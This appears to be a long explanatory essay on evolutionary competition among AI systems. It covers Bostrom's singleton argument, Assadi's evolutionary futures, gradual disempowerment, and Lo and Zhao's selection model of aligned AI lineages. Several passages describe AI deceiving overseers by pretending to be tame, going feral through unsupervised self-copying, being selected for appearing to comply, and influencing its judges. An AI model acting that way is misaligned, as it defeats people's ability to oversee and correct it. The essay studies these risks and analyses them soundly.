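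The result could be an economy full of structures more intricate than anything alive today, none of which feels anything. Bostrom compares them to multinational companies, which are complicated but have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. He objects to this outcome because the machines would have no experiences, so their wealth would benefit nobody. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself.

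This can happen only if splitting minds into modules is efficient and the modules are unconscious. Bostrom admits that modules might work well only when engineers tailor them to each other, in which case the best bundle could be about as large as a human mind. A module that can negotiate a contract may also be complex enough to have experiences of its own, and nobody has a test that would settle whether it does.

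In the other scenario, consciousness survives but play disappears. People value humour, love, games, sport and conversation for their own sake, and evolution gave them a taste for these things because it once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the fittest workers may be those who do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. How bad this would be depends partly on whether the workers enjoyed it.

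### Why art and humour once paid

Human ancestors lived under far harsher competition than most people do now, and they still danced and told jokes. A standard explanation is that displays that take a lot of time or energy are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates.

Suppose an impressive display wins a partner worth 10 units of resources. If the display takes 6 units from a strong competitor and would take 15 from a weak one, only strong competitors will display, so partners can treat the display as reliable evidence of strength. Now suppose an inspector can certify strength for 1 unit. A strong competitor who uses the inspector instead wins the same partner and saves 5 units, so the display disappears.

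Bostrom expects direct checks to take over some of the role of display among advanced minds. Banks already judge borrowers by their account statements rather than their watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. He adds that much display in nature is connected with sex, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. But display can survive even when it has no value. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth. Future signals might be beautiful or ugly, and selection wouldn't favor one over the other.

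The point about auditing seems strong. Even someone who can read a mind's software may be able to judge some abilities, such as inventiveness, only by seeing the mind perform. But a trial job would reveal those abilities as well as a poem would.

### Losing everything and losing a share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and spend some of their resources on worthwhile activities. Competitors might take everything these agents own, in which case the agents die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep all they have while their share of the total shrinks towards zero, as lineage B's did while both lineages were growing.

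Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the competitors would reach the unclaimed matter and energy of space first. Someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to live well might disagree. A few billion people living secure and happy lives in a galaxy otherwise filled with unfeeling machines would be a terrible waste by his standard, but nobody would be worse off than today.

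### Changing what pays

Bostrom thinks we can't protect eudaemonic agents just by preventing their competitors from arising. Error correction could nearly eliminate copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, grow, enhance themselves or combine modules. Preventing all of that would require a static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. In any case, some people alive today would willingly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

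Bostrom therefore considers changing the fitness function, the rule that relates an agent's traits to how fast it multiplies. Laws and customs already help to determine who does well, and a society could set them so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some niche. A ban on outsourcing would be a crude way to do this and would waste a productive technique, so Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He doesn't want to eliminate non-eudaemonic agents, since unconscious robots that own property might increase total wealth so much that conscious beings end up with more.

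The tax can be small. In the earlier example of lineages A and B, B spends its 1% on music. If B holds half of all resources, a tax on A of 0.5% per period, paid to B, makes them grow equally fast. If B holds only 1%, a tax of 0.01% is enough, because A is so much larger than B.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who love music could protect their way of life in a free market by paying for music themselves. More productive competitors could rob them or get governments to pass unfair laws. Some of their descendants will stop caring about music, and the group will shrink unless as many outsiders start to care. And if a million people all want music to exist in the distant future, each will see that her own contribution makes almost no difference and spend her money on something else.

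Of these three problems, property is the one people might influence early. On the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argued for giving AI systems property rights so that they come to rely on the same property system as humans. That could make robbery less attractive, but it wouldn't solve the other two problems.

### Why the power has to be single

If the government that taxes lineage A rules only one country, the tax protects B there, but selection then works between countries. Suppose a neighbouring country starts at the same size and protects no lineage. If B holds half the resources of the country with the tax, that country grows 0.5% more slowly than its neighbour each period, and after about 920 periods it is 1% of its neighbour's size. If B holds only 1% of the resources, the same decline takes about 46,000 periods.

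Bostrom argues for a singleton, a power with no outside rivals, because it could favour things other than its own productivity without losing to competitors. A local power that did so would lose to powers that didn't. He adds that local powers might abandon their protections early if they could foresee this.

Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents might survive an open conflict without a singleton by forming alliances. Minds that can inspect each other might be able to commit to these permanently, and a eudaemonic agent that joined the winning side on good terms would then be safe forever. But an alliance that nobody can leave or defeat is itself a singleton, so Bostrom thinks it would be better to create one without fighting a war first.

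His singleton doesn't have to be a world state. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. It could be minimal, interfering only when something threatens its basic rules.

The argument requires that competition be harmful by default, that eudaemonic living remain a competitive disadvantage for as long as competitors exist, and that those competitors be able to exploit it. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid most of this disadvantage by postponing happiness until they have settled the last galaxy. If they can then defend what they hold, they need no singleton. Bostrom considers agents that stay competitive by suppressing their eudaemonic inclinations, but he imagines them having to do so forever. Whether a singleton is the only remedy therefore depends heavily on whether defence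 eventually becomes easy.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats defence as a separate way to avoid an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary. A future is still chosen if a world government deliberately lets businesses compete for customers, or if the parties reach a compromise that leaves each of them a little dissatisfied.

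In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the inhabitants of almost any future will probably think it reasonable, because agents work better when they approve of their circumstances. The people who lived before the change therefore have to judge whether it was good. Still, an evolutionary future needn't be bad.

Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farming produces more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. He grants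 that there are no first-hand records from the period and that his account is only plausible. It shows how each community could act sensibly while the whole species moved towards a life few would have chosen.

Many modern practices survive although they put countries at a disadvantage, which seems to count against Assadi's view. His example is rules that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. One of his answers is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to keep up. Before the practices best suited to one level of technology can spread everywhere, technology advances and different practices become advantageous. If invention eventually slows down, selection will have time to catch up. The earlier discussion of faithful successors treated slower invention as helpful for preserving values, because lineages would have fewer new designs to check, but it also gives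 selection longer to act on whatever differences remain.

### Three ways to prevent one

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have unwanted results. Assadi notes that political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might join together voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest after a sudden burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. That is somewhat too high, because a country with 15% that gained on the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 75%. That might still be enough to conquer the rest.

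Strong multilateral coordination could also bring evolution under control, without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey solved a problem like that of Alexander's fish farmers. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting spots. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves.

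States find this harder because they hide their strength and can't commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. Both would do better to divide it 60 to 40 without fighting, but the first country would then be stronger and might demand the rest. Assadi discusses possible solutions, such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and robots that rivals build together to enforce one. Joint engineering has its own dangers. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote an inspection program that looked honest but would accept objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads.

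Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by reading each other's code. Assadi thinks this expectation is premature, because a system built from neural networks may understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains. His doubt also applies to Millidge's worry that AI systems will read each other's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible.

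The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage. If attackers can't take what a group owns, the group can live as it likes and ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of space will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another. But people would have to put off enjoying their resources until they were safe, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

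Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include most cases of strong multilateral coordination, so he and Assadi disagree less about the first two conditions than their terms suggest. Assadi does add a real alternative, which is defence.

### A lower bound

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability. He gives no numbers, so the following are made up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no lasting world government arises. Given that, suppose there is a 60% chance of no strong multilateral coordination. Given both of those, suppose there is a 70% chance of no strong defensive advantage. The chance that all three are absent is

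0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

On these numbers, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. It could be higher because an evolutionary future could also happen even when one of the conditions holds. For example, a world government might exist but do nothing about competition.

The 21% figure is a bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. That isn't quite obvious, because competition might lead where most people wanted to go anyway. In the interview, Assadi allows that farming could have turned out to be such a case, but he says he cares more about whether anyone was able to choose. If an evolutionary future is one that nobody was able to choose, the assumption is close to true by definition. If it must also be one that most people didn't want, the product has to be multiplied by the chance that uncontrolled competition goes in an unwanted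 direction. A two-thirds chance would lower the bound to 14%. Assadi also says to reduce the figure for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 10% chance of that would turn 21% into about 19%.

Each later probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Strong defence makes conquest difficult, so if the world never comes under one government, defence is more likely to be strong. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them could easily give too high a figure.

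Still, the exercise shows, as Assadi intends, that dismissing the possibility requires considerable confidence that at least one of the conditions holds. If each condition has a 50% chance of being absent, the product is 12.5%. For the product to fall below 1%, three equal chances would each have to be about 21% or less.

### Competition that has already begun

Bostrom and Assadi mostly write about the distant future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that works through existing institutions and doesn't require any AI to seize power or disobey its owner. Firms that replace people with cheaper AI can undercut firms that don't. States that rely on AI for revenue and defence need their citizens less, and rivalry with other states discourages them from limiting that reliance. Culture also changes by selection among competing variants,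 and AI systems could produce and spread a growing share of these. The changes reinforce one another, since people who have lost their economic importance have less influence over the state that might have protected it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that states gave their citizens education and political rights because they needed productive workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said. His personal estimate is a 70–80% chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100, though he admits he has no decisive argument against humans keeping a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

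Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technology. He expects conflict over AI to cause reversals and sudden breaks rather than a smooth decline. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it weakens the claim about competition less, because a country whose citizens successfully resist automation still has to compete with countries whose citizens don't. Resistance would have to change the conditions of competition for all of them, so Kulveit and colleagues look to international coordination. They also warn that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government that taxes AI to support people who have lost their jobs makes those people dependent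 on the government.

### The cost of control

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the diagnosis but finds all the known remedies horrible. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He says that whether to promote one now is a separate question from whether one is ultimately necessary.

Assadi supports this point with the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no free neighbours to show its people, or even its own elite, that life could be better. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could safely forbid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. Hanson's worry that a global system would decay with nothing to replace it also applies here.

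The made-up probabilities behind the lower bound above can be used to compare this risk with the one a world government is meant to remove. Without a world government, the chance of an evolutionary future was at least 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If a third of those futures would be disasters, the risk from having no world government is about 14%. A world government would then make things worse if it had more than a 14% chance of becoming an equally disastrous permanent tyranny, even if it prevented all of those disasters.

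A well-meaning singleton could also lock in a mistake. To subsidise eudaemonic minds, it needs a test for them, and minds that pass the test will multiply whether or not they feel anything. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market went wrong in much the same way. A singleton would also have no neighbours whose better results could alert it to a bad rule, as a country does. Bostrom replies that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment because it would keep the power to step in later. But he also says it must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution from succeeding, and if the constitution contains the mistake, a successful challenge may be the only way to correct it.

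Control also has to last. Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. Bostrom suggests giving every space colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, and checking successors more strictly as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. But for control to have any chance of lasting forever, the risk has to fall fast enough that its sum over all generations is finite. If the chance of losing control is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of still having control after *n* generations is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the singleton has about a 50% chance of lasting forever.

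Assadi also doubts that effort would achieve much. He measures the tractability of value erosion, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competition, as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion | an effort to prevent it).

Someone who fears value erosion because she thinks competition shapes history more than decisions do should also expect her own decisions to have little effect on history.

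He suggests in a footnote that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. If several powers remain, people under a bad one can see how others live, and members can abandon an agreement that turns out to be a mistake. But they can also abandon a good agreement when doing so would give them an advantage.

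## Human choice as the selecting force

Companies, customers and regulators already decide, without a singleton, which AI systems multiply. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that these choices make the evolution of AI more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves, and that competition between companies therefore gives little reason to expect selfish machines. Lo and Zhao ask whether human choices would keep favouring helpful AI over many generations. They prove theorems about a simplified world, and most of these describe ways people could lose their influence.

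### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions for selection are only a minimum. Boudry and Friederich borrow a finer measure from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that typical cases of natural selection have to a high degree and marginal cases have to a lower degree. The dimensions include how closely copies match their originals, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread at different rates but never mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow and shrink without producing offspring.

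AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Most animals get their traits from a small number of parents, but an AI company can borrow ideas from any competitor, so lineages mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while biological evolution mostly makes small changes. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. A breeder can choose which variants to produce and which to keep, and they think the second choice matters more. For example, a breeder who relies on random mutations but breeds only the gentlest puppies will still end up with gentle dogs.

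Lo and Zhao reach a related result in their companion paper on the speed of adaptation. When the members of two lineages learn, they behave more alike, so the lineages' growth rates converge and selection has less to act on.

Boudry and Friederich object that the selfishness Hendrycks predicts is typical of blind selection, where nobody is doing the choosing.

### Tame, fierce and feral

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates. Dogs qualify, and people have made most of them meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) applies the same test to language models. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with rival models in the wild and reproduced.

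Boudry concedes that breeding has changed animals only superficially. After thousands of years of domestication, cattle still kick when distressed, because they descend from wild animals that had to survive. He thinks AI could be tamer than cattle, since developers don't have to start from a creature with a survival instinct. That is plausible, although language models learn from human writing, which mostly depicts people who want to stay alive.

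Domesticated AI systems, whose reproduction humans control, can still be dangerous. An army could have complete control over which AI weapons are reproduced and select the most lethal ones. For Boudry and Friederich, the evolutionary danger begins when systems go feral, meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and differ in ways that affect how well they spread. They add that feral systems might plan their own successors. Selection still wouldn't be blind in that case, but this is little comfort because humans would no longer be doing the planning.

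A machine that understood its breeders might also pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection seems circular, because only a machine that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend. That reply looks mistaken. Selection only has to explain why a variant spreads, not where it first came from, and one slightly selfish model that passes its tests is enough to start with. Their better reply is that natural selection would be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. How likely that is depends on how good the tests are.

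### What buyers pay for

Competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, and Boudry and Friederich credit regulation, better engineering and passengers' demand for safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competing operators would cut corners.

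The likely reply is that buyers can reward traits that harm everyone. Airline passengers pay for safety because they are on the plane, but the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it harms. Suppose that each month a ruthless assistant earns its user $100 more than an honest one would, and costs each of a million other people a tenth of a cent. Any one user gains by choosing it, but if all million people choose it, each gains $100 and loses about $1,000. Alexander's fish farmers are in the same position. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, selfish assistants spread because users copied whoever was doing better.

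Dog breeding is another example. Some people wanted aggressive dogs, so breeders produced the American Bully XL, which can seriously endanger people who never chose to own one.

Boudry and Friederich partly anticipate this reply. They claim only that competition can produce safe products when consumer preferences, regulation and liability law favor safety, and they acknowledge that markets can have results nobody intended. Their nuclear example is better evidence about regulation than about buyers. Boudry attributes the industry's growing safety mainly to public fear of radiation, and thinks the resulting rules are now excessive.

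They also give two reasons why rules may work less well for AI. First, engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Second, developers don't understand the inner workings of the systems they select. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. This is true, but they also report that some of those breeders produced poisonous potatoes.

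AI can also lead to bad outcomes without being selfish. Boudry argues, probably correctly, that even hostile states wouldn't want an AI that ignores its makers' instructions, but an obedient AI can still serve its owner in a contest that leaves everybody worse off. Making the AI tamer wouldn't end that contest.

### A model of rescue

Lo and Zhao point out that depending on people isn't enough to make machines kind, although Butler expected it would be. If a helpful lineage makes humanity richer, and a richer humanity builds more computers for everyone's AI, unhelpful lineages benefit without helping. Helpfulness can survive selection only if the lineage that helps gets something its competitors don't. In the simplest version of their model, that advantage is a better chance of rescue after a disaster.

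The individuals in the model are instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 generations fit into one human generation. In each generation, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An instance counts as aligned if it provides a service to people, whatever it may want. The service uses a share *c* of the resources the instance could have put into multiplying. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into multiplying. Each lineage has a heritable aligned share *f*, the fraction of its instances that are aligned.

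With probability *p*, a generation brings a shock that hits every instance of a lineage at once. People then restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The accuracy *s* runs from ½, when people don't discriminate at all, to 1, when they never make a mistake. A restored instance leaves *hH* instances in the next generation, and the lineage's capacity to repair itself adds *hA* for every instance, restored or not. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m*. The averages are therefore:

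| | Shock (probability *p*) | Normal generation (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *s* × *hH* + *hA* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*) × *hH* + *hA* | *m* |

Being aligned costs a lineage something in normal times and helps it in a shock.

### Why a mixture grows fastest

Let *p* be 0.02 and *c* be 0.1, with perfect targeting, no self-repair and *hH* equal to 1. Shocks then come once every 50 generations on average. Consider a run of 50 generations with exactly one shock.

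An entirely self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal times but disappears in the shock, because nobody restores any of it. An entirely aligned lineage survives the shock intact, but in each of the 49 normal generations it leaves only 0.9 times as many instances as a self-directed one would. It ends at 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, of the size a self-directed lineage would reach in 49 generations without a shock. A lineage with an aligned share of 20% loses four-fifths of its instances in the shock, but in normal times it grows at 0.98 times the full rate. It ends at 0.2 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 7.4%, of that size, which makes it 13 times as large as the entirely aligned lineage.

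Average growth in a single generation is a poor predictor of which lineage survives here. If *m* is 1.5, self-directed instances leave 1.47 instances on average and aligned ones 1.34, yet the entirely self-directed lineage is the one that dies out. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation that leaves no instances ends the lineage, however large it had grown.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If a lineage multiplies by *g*₁ in a shock and by *g*₂ in a normal generation, then after *T* generations with *S* shocks it has multiplied by *g*₁ to the power *S* times *g*₂ to the power *T* − *S*. Over a long time, *S*/*T* approaches *p*, so the average logarithm of growth per generation approaches

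*p* log *g*₁ + (1 − *p*) log *g*₂.

A lineage with a higher value eventually outnumbers one with a lower value by any factor you like. For a lineage with aligned share *f*, the table gives

*g*₁ = (1 − *s*)*hH* + *hA* + *f* × *r* × *hH* and *g*₂ = *m*(1 − *fc*),

where *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how strongly people favour aligned instances. Raising *f* slightly increases growth in a shock and reduces it in normal times. The best share is the one where the two proportional effects, weighted by how often they occur, are equal:

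*p* × *r*/(1 − *s* + *hA*/*hH* + *fr*) = (1 − *p*) × *c*/(1 − *fc*).

Multiplying out gives an equation with only one power of *f*, and its solution is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*.

If this is negative the best share is 0, and if it is above 1 the best share is 1.

### How much help selection favours

The first term, *p*/*c*, is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping people takes more resources. The second term is how much of this incentive a lineage loses when people restore self-directed instances by mistake. The third term grows as the lineage gets better at repairing itself.

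With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, perfect targeting and no self-repair give an aligned share of 20%, the most that rescue alone can achieve with these numbers. If people are right 95% of the time, the share falls to about 14.6%. If the lineage can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, it falls to about 3.7%. Together, these two seemingly small changes cut the share by more than four-fifths.

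Setting the formula equal to zero gives two thresholds. For selection to favour any alignment at all, accuracy must satisfy

*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *hA*/*hH*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*],

and self-repair must satisfy

*hA*/*hH* < *rp*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

In the example, people must be right more than 85.5% of the time even if the lineage can't repair itself. If it can repair itself a tenth as well as people can, they must be right more than 92.6% of the time. If people are right 95% of the time, the lineage's capacity for self-repair must stay below about 13% of human capacity. Once it reaches about 20%, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

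Theorem 1 in the paper covers a more general case, in which people also hand out rewards in normal generations. A rewarded instance leaves *mB* extra instances, and people choose whom to reward with the same accuracy *s*. If *s* is ½, the best aligned share is zero. If *s* is above ½ and *rB* is at least *c*, the best share is 100%, because the rewards alone cover what it costs to help. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in the place of relatedness. In the remaining case the first term of the formula becomes

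*p*[1 + (1 − *s*)*B*]/(*c* − *rB*),

and the other two terms stay as they were.

Rewards have a much stronger effect than rescue. At 95% accuracy and without self-repair, a reward worth 5% of normal output raises the aligned share from 14.6% to about 31%. A reward worth a little over 11% makes full alignment the best policy no matter how rare shocks are. Paying for good behaviour in ordinary times is also closer to what customers do.

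But this model leaves out the buyers who reward harmful traits. Lo and Zhao assume that *s* is never below ½, so people either favour aligned instances or treat all instances alike. If people preferred the self-directed ones, aligned instances would do worse in shocks and in normal times, and the best share would be zero. The model therefore shows what happens if human choice mostly favours aligned instances, an assumption the critics of Boudry and Friederich would dispute.

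### How people lose their influence

The formula treats self-repair as given, but a lineage might invest in it. Suppose each unit of output it invests buys *ζ* units of self-repair. Spending the same unit on helping people buys *r* × *hH*/*c* units of expected rescue. If *ζ* is below that figure, Lo and Zhao prove that the best policy is to help people and invest nothing. If *ζ* is above it, the best policy is to invest and help nobody. (Their proof assumes that *p* is no greater than *c*.)

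With 95% accuracy and *c* = 0.1, the switch comes when a unit of investment yields nine times *hH*. Just below that point, the lineage gives up about 1.5% of its normal output to help people; just above it, about the same share goes to protecting itself and people get nothing. A small technical improvement could therefore end all the help at once, with no gradual decline as a warning.

Population growth can have the same result without any technical improvement. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows. In the example with 95% accuracy, if self-repair starts at 1% of the human help available per instance, the last alignment disappears once the AI population has grown a little more than thirteenfold.

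Whether it stays away depends on whether AI can keep growing with no human help, which it can when

*p* log *hA* + (1 − *p*) log *m* > 0.

This requirement is weak. If *m* is 1.5 and shocks come once in 50 generations, a lineage satisfies it even if each shock leaves only three instances in a billion, because 49 good generations are more than enough to rebuild. If the condition fails, the AI population can't grow without limit, and alignment may come back each time a shock reduces the population.

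People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoration, because checking takes work and everyone benefits from the resulting good behaviour whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao model this with two heritable types of human. Careful people judge accurately, which slows their own growth, and careless people restore systems at random. If careless people get the full benefit, careful people always grow more slowly and eventually disappear, and so does the AI population's alignment.

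If some of the benefit goes only to those who check, careful people can survive, but they need a critical mass. In the running example without self-repair, if careful people are right 95% of the time, at least 79% of the population must be careful before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, careful people bear the burden of checking without any benefit. Once the threshold is passed, increasing the share of careful people produces more alignment, which makes being careful more beneficial. More influential AI also increases that benefit, so the outcome can depend on whether AI becomes important before careful people disappear.

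Free riding could spread much faster among real people than in the model, where it spreads through careless people having more children. Real people can stop checking as soon as somebody else is doing it. On the other hand, real governments can tax everyone to pay inspectors, as they do for food and aircraft, and the model has no such institutions.

A similar calculation applies to the skills people would need if AI failed. Suppose keeping those skills reduces people's growth by a share *cH*, and a failure that only people with the skills survive occurs with probability *pH* in each human generation. The share of people who keep the skills then settles at *pH*/*cH*, capped at 100%. If the probability of failure is 10% and keeping the skills reduces growth by 30%, a third of people keep them. If AI becomes ten times as reliable, so that the probability falls to 1%, only about 3% do. This resembles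 the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it gets worse as AI becomes more reliable.

### When some alignment isn't enough

Selection can favour some helpful behaviour and still leave too little of it for people to survive. To show this, Lo and Zhao need an equation for human growth. They suppose that people would grow at some rate *G* without AI, that aligned activity adds to human growth and self-directed activity reduces it:

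human growth = *G* + *E*[*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*].

Here *b* is the benefit of aligned activity, *d* is the harm of self-directed activity, and *E* is AI's influence on human life, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If *E* can rise to at most *E*max, people need an aligned share above

(*d* − *G*/*E*max)/(*b* + *d*).

Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can outgrow people without their help, the two populations can both grow without limit when the aligned share is above this figure, but the human population falls to zero when the share is below it.

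If AI's influence has no ceiling, the required share is *d*/(*b* + *d*). With the 20% share from perfect targeting, people survive only if aligned activity does more than four times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm. The required ratio rises to almost six with the 14.6% share and about 26 with the 3.7% share. If people instead need an aligned share of 10% and there is almost no self-repair, targeting that is right more than 85.5% of the time is enough for some alignment, but people survive only if it is right more than about 91.5% of the time. Between those two accuracy levels, AI systems would be doing useful work while the human population declined.

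The human and AI populations can also reinforce each other's growth or decline. A larger human population can restore more AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and this helps the human population grow further. A shrinking human population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point, and alignment rose above the required share within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run where people did well, five shocks hit in the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where people died out. The early disasters slowed the growth of AI, giving people time to build up their capacity to help.

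Complete dependence protects people in a different way. If AI can't repair itself at all, a declining human population leaves it more and more exposed to shocks. AI then shrinks and does less harm, so people can recover. Under some further assumptions, Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't go to zero in this case. The proof doesn't rule out extinction in practice, because a population in the model can fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover.

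### After restrictions end

So far people have influenced AI only through rescue and rewards. They can also restrict which systems anyone may deploy, fund or copy, and a strong enough restriction on self-directed systems makes alignment the faster-growing policy. But someone has to judge which systems are aligned. When that judgment is imperfect, selection can favor systems for appearing to comply, and harsher penalties can make this worse.

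Restrictions that do produce real alignment may not have a lasting effect. Once they end, the population shifts towards whichever available type grows fastest under the remaining conditions. Suppose people then restore systems indiscriminately, helping reduces output by 5%, and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation. A starting ratio of 100 fully aligned instances to each self-directed one would fall below 8 to 1 after one human generation, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077.

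Erosion is much slower if people keep targeting their help. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after restrictions ended. In the long run it fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, typically taking 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to those values. In one case the final share was below what people needed to survive. Several generations of people could live with well-behaved AI and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

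Selection acts only on types that exist. If people eliminate every type with an aligned share below 80% while they still have control, the population's aligned share can't fall below 80% until retraining or some other change introduces a less aligned type. The outcome also depends on when people start targeting their help. If their targeting already favours some alignment when restrictions end, the population moves towards the best share, though types more aligned than that still lose ground. If they start a human generation late, aligned types may have to recover from the small remnant in the example above.

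### Theorems, assumptions and guesses

The formula for the best share, the two thresholds and the long-run results are theorems, so they hold in any world that meets the assumed conditions. Nobody has shown that AI lineages face shocks that wipe out all instances except those people restore, or that the people restoring them would favour the ones that help humanity. A company whose model fails will usually want to restart it because it makes money.

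The human growth equation is also an assumption, and Lo and Zhao say they didn't derive it from any account of how people produce and consume things. They assume self-directed AI slows human growth. An AI that ignored people might not slow it, and then the result about human extinction wouldn't follow.

The mixture depends on instances of the same lineage acting independently. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, where all instances take the same action in each generation. The lineage can no longer spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, full alignment then requires people to be right more than 99.4% of the time, even without self-repair. If people are always right, self-repair must be below about 0.6% of human capacity, compared with about 20% when instances act independently. Exact copies of one model might well behave alike,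 so the reliance on independence is a serious limitation.

Much of the analysis also assumes that AI lineages reach the best share immediately, though selection can be slow. At 95% accuracy without self-repair, a lineage with the best share grows only about 1.1% faster per generation than one that never helps. If it starts a hundredth as large, it will take more than 400 generations on average to catch up, or over 200 years at six months per generation. Developers would redesign their models many times in that period, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that deliberate choices matter more than slow differences in survival.

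Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that their model leaves out the companies and other institutions through which real selection works, and that capable systems might anticipate selection or try to influence the people who judge them. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of the mathematical results, checking each system's output with the other, and that they reviewed the text themselves. The paper is still a draft.

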